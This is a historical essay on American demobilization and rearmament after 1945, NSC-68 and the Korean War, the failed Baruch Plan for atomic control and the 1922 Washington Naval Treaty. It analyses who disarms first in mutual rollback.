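In a message of 3 March 1947, Truman (1947) told Congress that the country had an "absolute" requirement for 1,070,000 men in the Army and 571,000 in the Navy. The War Department expected to lose about 30,000 soldiers a month and could count on recruiting only about 20,000, which would leave the Army some 120,000 short by July 1948. Truman let conscription expire at the end of the month anyway, on the understanding that the services would ask for it back if recruiting failed. A week later, in his *Special Message to the Congress Recommending Establishment of an Office of Selective Service Records* (1947), he proposed to liquidate the draft system "except for its records", which would make conscription quicker to restore.

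On 25 July, the day before he signed the National Security Act, Truman (1947) also approved a resolution that affected some 175 statutory provisions. It ended some emergency and war powers at once and others within a year.

The risk Truman had taken with the draft soon became clear. By the end of January 1948 the Army had 552,000 soldiers instead of the planned 667,000. On 18 February General Alfred Gruenther, the director of the Joint Staff, told Truman that fewer than two and a half Army divisions were available for an emergency, and that trouble in Greece, Italy, Korea or Palestine would force the United States to partially mobilize. Truman apparently made no response, and the Joint Staff, though Congress had made it permanent, could not fix the shortage itself.

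A week later the Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, and on 5 March General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Germany, sent a telegram that Washington read as a warning of war. On 17 March Truman asked Congress to revive the draft. Congress passed the bill on 19 June, and he signed it on 24 June. The coup and Clay's telegram explain the renewal better than the Berlin blockade does. The American Interest connects the renewal with the blockade, but the Soviet Union did not fully cut the land routes to the western half of the city until the day Truman signed.

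Truman had also asked for universal military training, which would build up a large reserve by giving young men in general some training. Lobbying groups strongly opposed it, and at Forrestal's suggestion he dropped it for the time being. Congress preferred aircraft. The House voted 343 to 3 for an air procurement bill, and the final law provided $822 million more than Truman had requested. He signed it but announced that he would not spend the extra money immediately.

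### Truman's ceilings

After the coup the three services asked for $8.8 billion on top of the regular budget. Truman allowed about $3.2 billion, mainly because he feared inflation and wanted to avoid large deficits, but he also worried about how Moscow would see a build-up. Secretary of State George Marshall reported on 23 March that the president was "very specific" in opposing a large increase that the Soviet Union might take as a provocation. In May Marshall warned against war preparations that "would bring about the very thing we were taking steps to prevent". Truman agreed and said that "we are preparing for peace and not for war". Their reasoning fit the spiral model, even though their government was rearming at the time.

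The new institutions could do little to raise the next budget, for fiscal 1950, when the president refused. The services' first estimates came to almost $29 billion, twice Truman's ceiling. A committee of senior officers cut this to $23.6 billion. The Joint Chiefs cut it further but ended with two competing figures, $15.8 billion and $16.5 billion, because the Navy would not accept what the Army and Air Force proposed for it. Forrestal warned Truman in October 1948 that on $14.4 billion the United States could fight a war only by bombing the Soviet Union from bases in England. Truman let him prepare a larger budget but wanted it held in reserve so that the country would not appear to be arming for war. In 1949, with a recession threatening, the budget office pressed for still less, and by February 1950 the planning figure for military appropriations was $13 billion.

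For three years, the bodies created in 1947 produced war plans and estimates and argued over a fixed budget. The plans mattered later because they gave the services a program to use when the money came.

### NSC-68 and the war in Korea

In September 1949 the American government discovered that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic device, one to three years earlier than most experts had expected. That autumn the Communists completed their victory in China. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb and asked for a review of national strategy. Paul Nitze, the new head of policy planning at the State Department, led the group that wrote the review, which is known by its National Security Council number, NSC-68.

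Nitze's group presented the conflict as one between a free society and a "slave state" whose leaders wanted to dominate the world. They did not predict an early war, but the trend worried them. They calculated that the Soviet Union put 13.8 percent of its available resources into defense and the United States 6.5 percent, and they expected a Soviet stockpile of about 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954. At that point, they argued, the United States would be much less able to deter an attack, and the side with the stronger surviving conventional forces would increasingly have the advantage in a war. They rejected isolation, preventive war and a continuation of current policy. They recommended a rapid build-up by the United States and its allies, with more atomic weapons and enough other forces to make them less dependent on atomic weapons.

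NSC-68 contained no cost figures. Secretary of State Dean Acheson later admitted that this "was not an oversight". The drafters privately had in mind $35 billion to $40 billion a year, about three times the existing budget, and feared that a figure would get the paper rejected or set the services fighting over shares. Acheson also wrote that the paper's purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'". Nitze disputed that it was advocacy as much as strategy (Nitze and Drew 1994, *NSC-68*), but the planners had discussed how to put its message to the public in "Hemingway sentences". Because the paper was written to persuade, it is poor evidence of Soviet intentions, though good evidence of what its drafters feared.

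Two of the government's leading experts on the Soviet Union objected. George Kennan told Acheson that there was little reason to think the situation had become drastically worse, and that American anxiety was "largely of our own making". He feared a nuclear arms race. Charles Bohlen thought the paper oversimplified Soviet intentions, but he agreed that the United States needed stronger defenses. He wanted it to concentrate on better antitank, antiaircraft and antisubmarine weapons, partly because this was less likely to provoke Moscow. In Jervis's terms, these were arms that an observer could recognize as defensive.

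Truman did not adopt NSC-68 at first. He asked on 12 April what it would cost, and on 4 May he told reporters that the next military budget would be smaller than the current one. On 25 June North Korea invaded South Korea. Truman approved NSC-68 on 30 September, and the defense budget for fiscal 1951 eventually reached $48.2 billion. Spending lagged behind the budget because weapons take time to build and pay for. The Department of Defense history concludes that a modest increase would probably have come anyway, but that without the Korean War neither Truman, Congress nor the public was likely to have supported a build-up this large.

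The Joint Chiefs' first force plan under NSC-68, which they had largely developed before the Korean War, resembled what they had asked for in 1948. The crisis mostly made the government willing to fund an old demand. One way permanent bodies affect rearmament is by maintaining such requests until a government wants to pay for them, though they cannot compel it to.

The Korean War also reversed the repeal of wartime powers. On 16 December 1950 Truman proclaimed a national emergency, which remained in force until 1978, twenty-five years after the armistice. The forces shrank after the armistice but never returned to their earlier size. In 1960 the United States had 2,475,400 troops, a million more than in 1950, and still spent 9.3 percent of GDP on defense. It kept most of the expansion after this limited war because the rival it worried about was the Soviet Union, and the armistice had not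 changed that.

### The Soviet army and what the West thought of it

The Soviet Union demobilized too. Nikita Khrushchev told the Supreme Soviet in January 1960 that Soviet armed forces had fallen from 11,365,000 in May 1945 to 2,874,000 in 1948, then grown to 5,763,000 by 1955. He had a political reason to publish these figures, since he was announcing a new cut, but historians who have used the Soviet archives since 1991 give similar totals. The Soviet Union had cut its forces by about 75 percent by 1948, compared with 88 percent for the United States, and had twice as many troops left.

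Western governments believed the gap was wider. In the late 1940s their intelligence services commonly credited the Soviet Union with about four million men and 175 divisions. The number of divisions was the more misleading figure. Matthew Evangelista's 1982 article *Stalin's Postwar Army Reappraised* argued that only about a third of them were at full strength, another third were partly manned, and the rest were skeleton units that would need reservists before they could fight. A full Soviet division was also smaller than an American one. Phillip Karber and Jerald Combs replied in 1998 that analysts had counted the divisions fairly well and that the Soviet Union could have filled many of them quickly. Their objection weakens the claim that the threat was imaginary, but an army that must first call up its reserves is less able to attack by surprise, because the call-up gives warning.

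The estimates of atomic weapons were more accurate. In February 1950 the CIA forecast that the Soviet Union would have 100 bombs by 1953 and 200 by the end of 1955. Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who compile histories of nuclear arsenals, later estimated 120 and 200. The CIA had less reason to assume that the Soviet Union could deliver them to all the main American targets. The Soviet bomber, the Tu-4, was a copy of the American B-29 and could reach most of the United States only on a one-way flight.

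American war planners based their plans on the pessimistic view. The emergency plan that the Joint Chiefs approved in May 1948 assumed that most of Western Europe and the Middle East would be lost early, and it called for an air offensive against Soviet industry to follow. Each side could therefore find the other alarming. The Soviet army was in the middle of Europe, and the United States was planning to bomb Soviet cities with atomic weapons, which only it had until 1949.

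### Spiral or aggression

Much of the record to 1949 fits a spiral between frightened states. The Soviet Union cut its army by three-quarters while recovering from enormous destruction. Kennan cited that destruction in June 1948 when he doubted that Moscow was planning a war of aggression. Even the Berlin blockade had a recognizable defensive purpose. In January 1949 Stalin hinted that he would resume negotiations if the Western allies postponed the creation of a West German government. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union less than eight years before, so Moscow had reason to fear a revived German state allied with the United States. Khrushchev later explained the growth of the Soviet army after 1948 as an answer to NATO and the American bomb. But he had a stake in that explanation, and his totals skip from 1948 to 1955, so they cannot show which side moved first.

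The Soviet atomic test did much to bring about NSC-68, but it provides little evidence of whether the Soviet Union was aggressive or afraid. A frightened state facing an American atomic monopoly would have wanted a bomb as much as an aggressor would, so the test does not count as evidence of aggression under Glaser's rule.

Korea is much stronger evidence for the deterrence model. Soviet documents that Kathryn Weathersby and others published in the 1990s show that Stalin turned down Kim Il Sung's requests to invade in 1949 and consented in early 1950. In between, American combat troops had left South Korea, the Soviet Union had tested its bomb and the Communists had won in China. South Korea posed no danger to the Soviet Union that would explain the invasion as self-defense. The American Interest argues that the lack of a clear multinational deterrent in Asia made the North Korean miscalculation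 possible. Stalin's change of mind suggests that he acted because he saw an opportunity, partly in American weakness in the region. The coup in Prague also came when American strength was near its lowest, although the Czechoslovak Communists had their own following and reasons to act.

Stalin was willing to let North Korea invade South Korea, which the United States seemed unlikely to defend. That does not show that he planned to conquer Western Europe, so it does not support the broader claim in NSC-68. Historians have not found a plan in the archives for such a conquest through an unprovoked attack. Truman's government nevertheless treated the invasion as a sign of what might happen in Europe and rearmed accordingly. In January 1951 Stalin told the party leaders and defense ministers of Eastern Europe to build large armies within two or three years. Historians still disagree about whether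 he was preparing to attack or expected to be attacked.

Both models probably apply, to different parts of this history. Stalin was an opportunist whom restraint did not reassure, and the deterrence model explains the decision to attack in Korea, which set off the American build-up. The spiral model better explains the build-up's size and duration, because each side then armed against a general war that neither seems to have intended. The case is awkward for anyone who wants to demilitarize, because real American restraint did not prevent the attack. But that failure does not prove that a stronger army in 1948 would have avoided the arms race.

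### Limits at home and interests that grew

The American state could have become far more militarized than it did. Aaron Friedberg, in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), finds that Americans' hostility to a strong central government limited the build-up, as did institutions that gave opponents many chances to block it. These constraints kept taxes below what the most ambitious plans required and prevented the government from introducing universal military training or directing industry as it had in wartime. Private companies rather than state arsenals came to make most of the weapons. Friedberg thinks these limits helped the United States in its long competition with the Soviet Union because they preserved the economy that its strength depended on.

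The history of Truman's budgets partly supports him. Domestic constraints had a more lasting effect on the form of the build-up than on its size. Opposition at home stopped universal military training, and fear of deficits and economic controls held spending down until June 1950. But those constraints gave way within months of the start of the Korean War, and spending nearly quadrupled in three years.

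Rivalry and the security dilemma may also have helped to create a different obstacle. In his farewell address of 17 January 1961, President Eisenhower said that the United States had acquired a vast, permanent arms industry, which it had lacked before the Second World War. By his account, 3.5 million people worked directly in the defense establishment, and the country spent more each year on military security than all its corporations earned in net income. He considered this necessary but warned against the "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" of the "military-industrial complex". If the government buys its arms from private firms, the firms, their workers and the members of Congress who represent them all have something to lose when a rivalry ends.

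Eisenhower warned about the influence of these interests but did not measure it. It is hard to separate from the influence of the Soviet threat, since for forty years both pushed toward higher military spending. The extra $822 million for aircraft in 1948 is a small example. The Air Force and its supporters in Congress wanted the money, the Joint Chiefs hoped to rehabilitate the aircraft industry, and Communists had just seized power in Czechoslovakia.

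### What happened when the rival disappeared

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, which made it possible to tell the two influences apart. If rivalry alone had sustained the forces and institutions the United States built after 1947, both should have shrunk sharply.

American forces shrank after the Cold War. According to the Census Bureau, the number of active-duty troops fell from 2,044,000 in 1990 to 1,384,300 in 2000, and defense spending fell from 5.2 percent of GDP to 3.0 percent. President George H. W. Bush also withdrew most American tactical nuclear weapons from abroad. A decade without a comparable rival removed most of what the Cold War had added after 1948, but did not return the country to the small peacetime forces of the 1930s. In 2000 the armed forces had four times as many people as in 1939 and almost as many as in 1948, although the population had nearly doubled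 since 1948.

The institutions hardly shrank. The National Security Council, the CIA, the Joint Chiefs, the Department of Defense and the separate Air Force all survived. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan proposed in 1991 to abolish the CIA and give its work to the State Department, but Congress did not act. The American Interest reports that the Council's professional staff grew from around 20 in the early 1960s to about 100 under George W. Bush, and reportedly more than doubled under Barack Obama. Inboden notes that the large reforms of the Pentagon in 1986 and of the intelligence services in 2004 both preserved the basic framework of 1947. He suggests that the vagueness of the law helped, because successive governments could put the same bodies to new uses. Strategic Air Command had a narrower purpose and was more exposed. It had spent the Cold War preparing to bomb the Soviet Union, and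 in 1992 the Air Force disbanded it and the nuclear mission passed to a new joint command.

This is an imperfect test because Russia kept a nuclear arsenal that could destroy the United States, and planners still had to prepare for other enemies, such as Iraq and North Korea. After September 2001, terrorism became a new reason to enlarge the intelligence services, so there were few years without a serious threat. The bodies' survival after 1991 also does not show that they would have become established without the Cold War. Over forty years of rivalry, presidents, officials and contractors had come to depend on them, a process Mabee calls path dependence.

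With those reservations, rivalry explains the size of the American forces much better than it explains the survival of the bodies that directed them. Troop numbers rose after the Korean War began and fell after 1991, as expected if the rival was the main cause. But most of the proposals for the bodies predated the break with Moscow, and the bodies outlasted the Soviet Union. A rival's disarmament can therefore remove the strongest argument for a large force but leave in place the organizations and some of the legal powers that a government acquired while the rival was armed. Somebody has to decide to end those, as Truman did with the OSS in 1945 and Congress did with the national emergency declared in 1950.

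## The Baruch Plan of 1946: a failed attempt to give up the bomb together

In 1946, while its army was still shrinking, the United States offered to give up the atomic bomb if other countries would accept international control of atomic energy. This was the first attempt at mutual rollback, in which rivals give up a capability built in the war together or in response to each other. The talks had stalled by the end of the year, largely because Washington and Moscow each wanted the other to take the first dangerous step.

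American officials did not expect their monopoly to last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the government's wartime science, predicted in September 1944 that other countries would catch up with the United States and Britain within three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that no nation could keep a monopoly on the bomb and that there was no adequate defense against it. Two months later the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls, and the American government needed a plan to present.

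### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

Secretary of State James Byrnes gave the task to a committee under Dean Acheson, then his undersecretary. Bush and Conant were members, as were John McCloy, who had helped save the wartime espionage service, and Major General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project. The committee turned to five consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

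The consultants first considered a simple ban that relied on inspectors for verification, which means checking that each party is keeping an agreement. They unanimously rejected inspection as the main safeguard. Making fuel for power stations and making explosive for bombs are largely the same process, so an inspector at a national plant would have to judge what its operators intended. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank as well as read the instruments. Good scientists would not want the job, and inspectors could not search effectively for a factory that used a process unknown to them. The consultants also made an argument close to Herz's, that a state suspecting its neighbor of cheating has a strong incentive to start its own secret program.

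They therefore proposed to take the dangerous stages out of national control. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that produced plutonium and enriched uranium, and be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. Nations could still do other research, make radioactive tracers for medicine, and run reactors on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would first treat to make it hard to use in a bomb.

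Under this arrangement, any uranium mine or enrichment plant outside the Authority would be a violation, whatever its owners claimed to be doing there, so inspectors would not have to judge motives. The consultants thought it would be impossible to hide a program that ran all the way from mine to bomb and was large enough to matter. Groves was less confident. In August 1946 he told American negotiators that it would not be difficult to hide any of the enrichment processes used at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, inside a large industrial plant, according to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946).

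The Authority could not defend its plants against the host country, and the consultants expected any UN guard to be little more than a token. They proposed instead to spread the plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one government seized those on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and could take over the plants on their own soil. In return for this warning, the plan would have shortened some countries' breakout time, the time a party that leaves an agreement needs to regain the capability it gave up. The American delegate to the UN commission later estimated that a country that seized a working plant might have a bomb in twelve months or less, whereas one starting from nothing might need several years.

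Barnard and colleagues said much less about the order in which countries would give things up. They insisted only that the Authority begin with raw materials, and left the rest of the schedule to negotiation because they thought the schedule might decide whether governments accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. They also assured American readers that if the effort collapsed during the transition, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Acheson's committee added in a covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. More than three years later, a Soviet delegate was still quoting that letter in the UN General Assembly, where another delegate replied that the letter had transmitted a technical report and not a plan.

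### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's answer

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to present the American proposal. According to OSTI's *International Control*, part of the U.S. Energy Department's history of the bomb project, Baruch accepted most of the consultants' proposals but made one major change, to enforcement. The consultants had deliberately left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the UN commission on 14 June, Baruch (1946) called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and insisted that no great power should be able to veto it. He argued that a country might have a bomb within a year of seizing a plant, which would leave too little time for a long debate.

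Baruch was also firmer than the consultants about the order of steps. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working effectively and the penalties were in place. He said that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it".

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June with a draft convention that reversed the order of the American plan. Signatories would promise never to use atomic weapons, stop making and storing them, and destroy all existing stocks within three months of the convention taking effect. Each state would have six months to pass laws against violations. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that Gromyko also wanted two committees, one to arrange exchanges of scientific and industrial information and the other to consider how to police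 production and organize sanctions. Britain, Canada, China, Brazil and Mexico all spoke in favor of the American approach.

The Soviet draft contained no international inspection. At the end of July, Gromyko told a closed committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, which could not guarantee peace, and that only cooperation among nations could make control work (N.Z. Press Association, *Atomic Energy Control*). He later cited the existing ban on poison gas as a precedent. This was a poor precedent for a ban that required states to destroy their stocks, because the major powers had held large stocks of gas throughout the war. The Otago Daily Times' *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) reported the objection that there was little reason to expect a "mere prohibition" of atomic weapons to work any better.

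The text of the UN Charter supported Gromyko's position on the veto. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he agreed that violators should face sanctions, and he was willing to let an inspection body decide some matters by majority vote. But sanctions had to go through the Council, where each of the five great powers had a veto. He said that removing the veto would mean assuming from the start that the great powers were the likely violators. They were, since few other countries could build a bomb, but the Soviet Union could also expect to lose most votes in the UN of 1946.

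The order of steps was a more serious obstacle than the veto, which received more attention than it deserved. Punishing a great power for building atomic weapons would probably have meant war, and a Soviet veto would not have stopped the United States from fighting one. The consultants' safeguard, in which other countries would take over the plants on their own soil, required no vote.

### Who moves first

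On paper, both proposals would have ended with no country having atomic weapons and some international body checking compliance. They differed in what each side would already have given up if the process broke down partway.

| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | The Authority surveys and takes control of uranium and thorium everywhere, including the Soviet Union. | The ban takes effect, and the United States destroys its bombs within three months. |
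| **Next** | The Authority takes over the dangerous plants and builds others abroad, while the United States releases its knowledge in stages. | States pass their own laws against violations and negotiate over controls. |
| **Last** | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stock. | International controls begin, if the negotiators can agree on them. |
| **If it stops halfway** | The Soviet Union has opened its territory and given up its uranium. The United States still has bombs. | The United States has no bombs. Nobody can check whether the Soviet Union is building them. |

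In the earlier illustration, disarming together is worth 4 to each state, both staying armed is worth 2, and disarming alone is worth 0. If the states move in turn, the first mover gets 4 if the other follows and 0 if the other does not. If it refuses to start, both stay armed and it gets 2. Going first is therefore better than refusing only if the chance that the other will follow is above 1/2. This is lower than the 2/3 that each state needed when both had to choose at once, but the first mover now bears all the risk, because the second can see what the first has done before it decides. Baruch and Gromyko each proposed an order in which his own country would move second.

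Moscow had good reason to doubt that Washington would follow, because the final American step had no date. At the August meeting Groves said all the stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped, so the United States would have kept its bombs until at least 1951. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Stalin could not have known either date in 1946, but he could see that the Americans would have a large say in when the last stage came. In the meantime foreign geologists and engineers would have surveyed the Soviet Union, and the United States would have kept what they learned even if it abandoned the plan.

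Washington had equal reason to reject the Soviet sequence. The United States would have destroyed its bombs before inspectors could look for a secret program in the Soviet Union, a closed country with a much larger army in Europe. The risk was limited, however, because Gromyko's draft banned weapons but left plants in national hands. The United States would have kept its factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford and the people who knew how to use them, so it could probably have rebuilt a stock of bombs faster than any other country could have built a first one. This was also a drawback for the Soviets, since the ban would not have ended the American lead.

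Jervis advised breaking a large exchange into small ones, in which each side gives up something at every step. Baruch's plan had many stages, but it asked the Soviet Union for major concessions early and left the American weapon until the end. The United States did offer knowledge along the way, and Acheson's committee thought the first disclosures might save a capable rival as much as one year out of five. But this was no substitute for a limit on the bombs themselves. It would have been more even for the United States to stop making bombs on the day surveyors entered the Soviet Union, and the consultants' design did not rule this out. Staged withdrawals of other capabilities, including AI command, raise the same question of what each side gives up at each step.

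### The vote in December

The Soviet position shifted slightly in the autumn. On 12 October, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that their case was weak because they seemed to oppose all verification. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov then asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved on 9 November. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes these cables, which come from Stalin's personal papers.

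On 30 December 1946, the UN commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's main provisions and the ban on the veto. Ten members voted in favor, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The majority had little practical value because the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. In March 1947, the Council asked the commission for a second report.

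In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an international commission whose inspectors would periodically visit mines and plants, and in 1948 it agreed that the ban and the controls could begin at the same time. This removed part of the dispute over who should move first. But governments would still have owned the plants, subject to periodic visits, and Lilienthal's consultants had rejected a similar system at the start.

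### Evidence of sincerity

Some American officials saw the negotiations partly as a way to put Moscow in the wrong. In October 1945, before there was any plan, Byrnes told two cabinet colleagues that he would urge Truman to procrastinate on international control, according to OSTI. In June 1946 the embassy in Moscow advised the State Department (1946) to propose unhampered inspection of military sites and factories, provided it could do so sincerely. A Soviet refusal would then expose the Soviet Union's "pretensions". While the UN commission was meeting that July, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

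State Department notes record the August meeting between Baruch's delegation and senior officers. Admiral Richmond Turner pointed out that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs, although the public seemed to think it had. General Matthew Ridgway thought it should destroy them only after every nation had proved its good faith at every stage. General George Kenney wanted to keep a stockpile in trust for the United Nations. He also suggested that a military committee under the Security Council certify when each stage was complete, which would have "the merit of retaining the veto". Kenney thus wanted a veto over the steps leading to American disarmament, even though Baruch was demanding that no country be able to veto punishment for violations.

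Groves told the same meeting that the plan had to look fair and reasonable even if the Russians rejected it, because the government would then need the support of the world and of American scientists. John Hancock, one of Baruch's deputies, said the delegation did not intend to compromise on its basic principles, which he considered the minimum for a workable system.

The participants also argued seriously about how disarmament might work, so these remarks do not prove that the offer was a sham. General Lyman Lemnitzer worried that if no international body held bombs, a nation would have more to gain by building and using its own. Ferdinand Eberstadt, whose study had led to the National Security Council, suggested that the United States hold the bombs in trust at first, then pass them to a UN force, and finally destroy them. Another adviser noted that the world would have more warning of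 an attack if no bombs existed. The delegation seems to have wanted an agreement, but only on terms that kept the United States ahead until the end of the process.

Stalin had launched a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The program and the 1949 test it led to are weak evidence of Soviet motives on their own. The cables are more informative, and show that Stalin and Molotov chose their words with great care. But the Wilson Center historians doubt that either man thought an agreement possible or desirable. They think the Soviet government wanted to keep the United States from gaining politically from its atomic monopoly, and so criticized Baruch while offering a reasoned alternative.

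Some forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up creating his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". This recollection, which Gromyko's son published in 2009, is late and ambiguous. If Stalin wanted the bomb because he expected the Americans to keep theirs, he was in the assurance game and a better schedule might have helped, but no schedule could have helped if he wanted it whatever they did.

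### Whether another plan could have worked

The argument over who was to blame began during the talks. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote to Truman on 23 July 1946 that American policy must look threatening from abroad. He asked how Americans would feel if Russia alone had the bomb, with long-range bombers and air bases within a thousand miles of their coasts. He wanted a treaty with a definite sequence of events. According to the press report *Wallace Again*, he favored seeking an accord even though the Soviet Union might prefer to stall until it had caught up. Truman demanded his resignation in September, after the letter became public. An editorial note to the *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt* records that Baruch called Wallace's account of the plan "misinformation or complete distortion", and that Wallace blamed the impasse on Baruch's "stern and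 inflexible" attitude.

Later writers also disagree. Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, suggests that the Cold War might never have happened if Acheson's effort had succeeded. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) argues that Stalin was close to having his own bomb and would not accept any plan that limited Soviet sovereignty. The Soviet program was still nearly three years from its first test, so "close" is an exaggeration, but the point about sovereignty is persuasive. Any version of the consultants' plan would have put foreign managers in charge of Soviet mines and factories, which even the later Soviet proposals never allowed.

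Stalin would therefore probably have rejected a fairer schedule too. Wallace still had the stronger argument about how to negotiate. Baruch asked so much of the Soviet Union before the United States gave up a single bomb that a frightened government would have refused as readily as an aggressive one, so Washington learned little from the refusal about which it faced. An early halt to bomb production would have been a better test of Soviet motives. It would have made the United States somewhat less secure, but Washington could have resumed production if Moscow gave nothing in return.

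### The Atomic Energy Act

While the international talks were failing, the United States changed who controlled its bomb. In February, Truman (1946) had told the bill's sponsor in *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control* that the subject was of "paramount importance and urgency". He signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August. At midnight on 31 December, a day after the UN vote, the Army handed the plants, laboratories and weapons of its wartime bomb project to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by Lilienthal.

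The Act carried out one part of demilitarizing by returning a wartime power to civilians. The new commission needed the president's consent, renewed at least once a year, to make bombs, and only he could order it to deliver them to the armed forces. In 1948 the military asked for custody of the weapons, and Truman refused. The United States could do all this without Soviet agreement or inspectors because the transfer did not weaken it.

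Congress also barred the commission from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed or a new treaty allowed it. Bomb production continued under civilian management. By Norris and Kristensen's count, the American stockpile grew from 9 bombs in 1946 to 170 in 1949.

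## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922: victors who agreed to scrap warships

In 1922, twenty-four years before the Baruch Plan failed, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to scrap much of their naval strength. They had fought on the same side in the First World War, but by 1921 they were building capital ships against one another. Capital ships were battleships and the faster but more thinly armored battle cruisers. The American program of 1916 provided for ten battleships and six battle cruisers, of which one battleship was complete. Japan planned an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight cruisers, all less than eight years old. Britain had begun spending money on four very large battle cruisers.

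All three governments were short of money. Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, puts naval construction at as much as a third of Japan's national budget. Britain had told its armed forces in 1919 to assume that no great war would come for ten years, and the U.S. Congress wanted to balance its budget. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, concludes that the treaty mostly ratified decisions that governments had already made. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, said of the eight-eight fleet that he wanted "to scrap it when given a chance". But wanting to stop was not enough, and in November 1921 Japan and the United States were both still building, like the wary states in the assurance game.

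### Hughes's offer

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the naval conference in Washington on 12 November 1921. Most delegates expected a speech of welcome, but he told them which ships each navy should scrap. He said the only adequate way out of the competition was "to end it now". *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) records his proposal that the United States give up fifteen new ships, on which it had already spent more than $330 million, and fifteen older ones. He also proposed that nobody build capital ships for at least ten years.

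Hughes based the cuts on the existing fleets, counting ships under construction. He feared that if each country argued from its own needs, the requirements would only grow.

The table's figures for tonnage offered and given up come from Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012). The rest come from the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

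| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tons Hughes proposed to scrap or cancel** | 846,000 | 583,000 | 449,000 |
| **Tons given up under the treaty** | 771,000 | 591,000 | 415,000 |
| **Capital ships kept, after agreed replacements** | 18 | 20 | 10 |
| **Ceiling for capital ships (tons)** | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| **Ceiling for aircraft carriers (tons)** | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |

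The ceilings produced the treaty's well-known 5:5:3 ratio. France and Italy also signed, with 175,000 tons of capital ships each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The ten-year halt had a few exceptions, including two new ships for Britain.

The treaty's timetable avoided the dispute over who should move first, which later divided Baruch and Gromyko. The treaty took effect only when all five countries had ratified it, in August 1923. The three main powers then had six months to disable their surplus ships by removing the guns, the ammunition and either the side armor or the engines. Within eighteen months they had to sink the ships or break them up, though each power could convert one into a target. Each country could also turn two of the hulls into aircraft carriers.

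### Why Japan accepted 60 percent

The Japanese navy considered 70 percent of American strength the least it could accept. Its planners assumed that an attacking fleet needed to be 1.5 times as large as the defender's. At 10:7 the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, which was too small, but at 10:6 it would be 1.67 times as large. Katō, who led the Japanese delegation, therefore asked for 10:7, and Hughes refused.

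Hughes knew more about Katō's instructions than Katō realized, because Herbert Yardley's secret code-breaking bureau, which worked for the State and War Departments, was reading Japan's diplomatic cables. On 28 November Tokyo told the delegation to avoid a clash with the United States and Britain. If necessary, the delegation could fall back first to 10:6.5 and then, in return for a freeze or reduction of Pacific fortifications, to 10:6. Tokyo wanted to avoid accepting Hughes's original terms without such a concession.

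Yardley's bureau had translated the cable by 2 December. NSA's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* concludes that Hughes then had only to keep pressing. Yardley compared it to playing stud poker after seeing the opponent's "hole card". Markle thinks the cables confirmed Hughes's position but did not change it. Hughes had proposed 10:6 before Tokyo sent the cable, and the American ambassador in Tokyo was independently reporting that the Japanese government strongly wanted an agreement. Markle is more persuasive, because Japan did not simply give way but got the freeze it had asked for. The cables made it less risky for Hughes to stand firm on the ratio, and they were unusually good evidence of Japan's aims, since Tokyo had not written them for Americans to read.

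Japan also had reason to fear that the talks would fail. Katō warned Tokyo on 1 December that if they did, a naval race might leave Japan with less than 60 percent. According to Costlow, senior naval officials in Tokyo agreed that Japan "cannot compete with the United States numerically". President Warren Harding had said privately that the United States would race if the others refused to agree.

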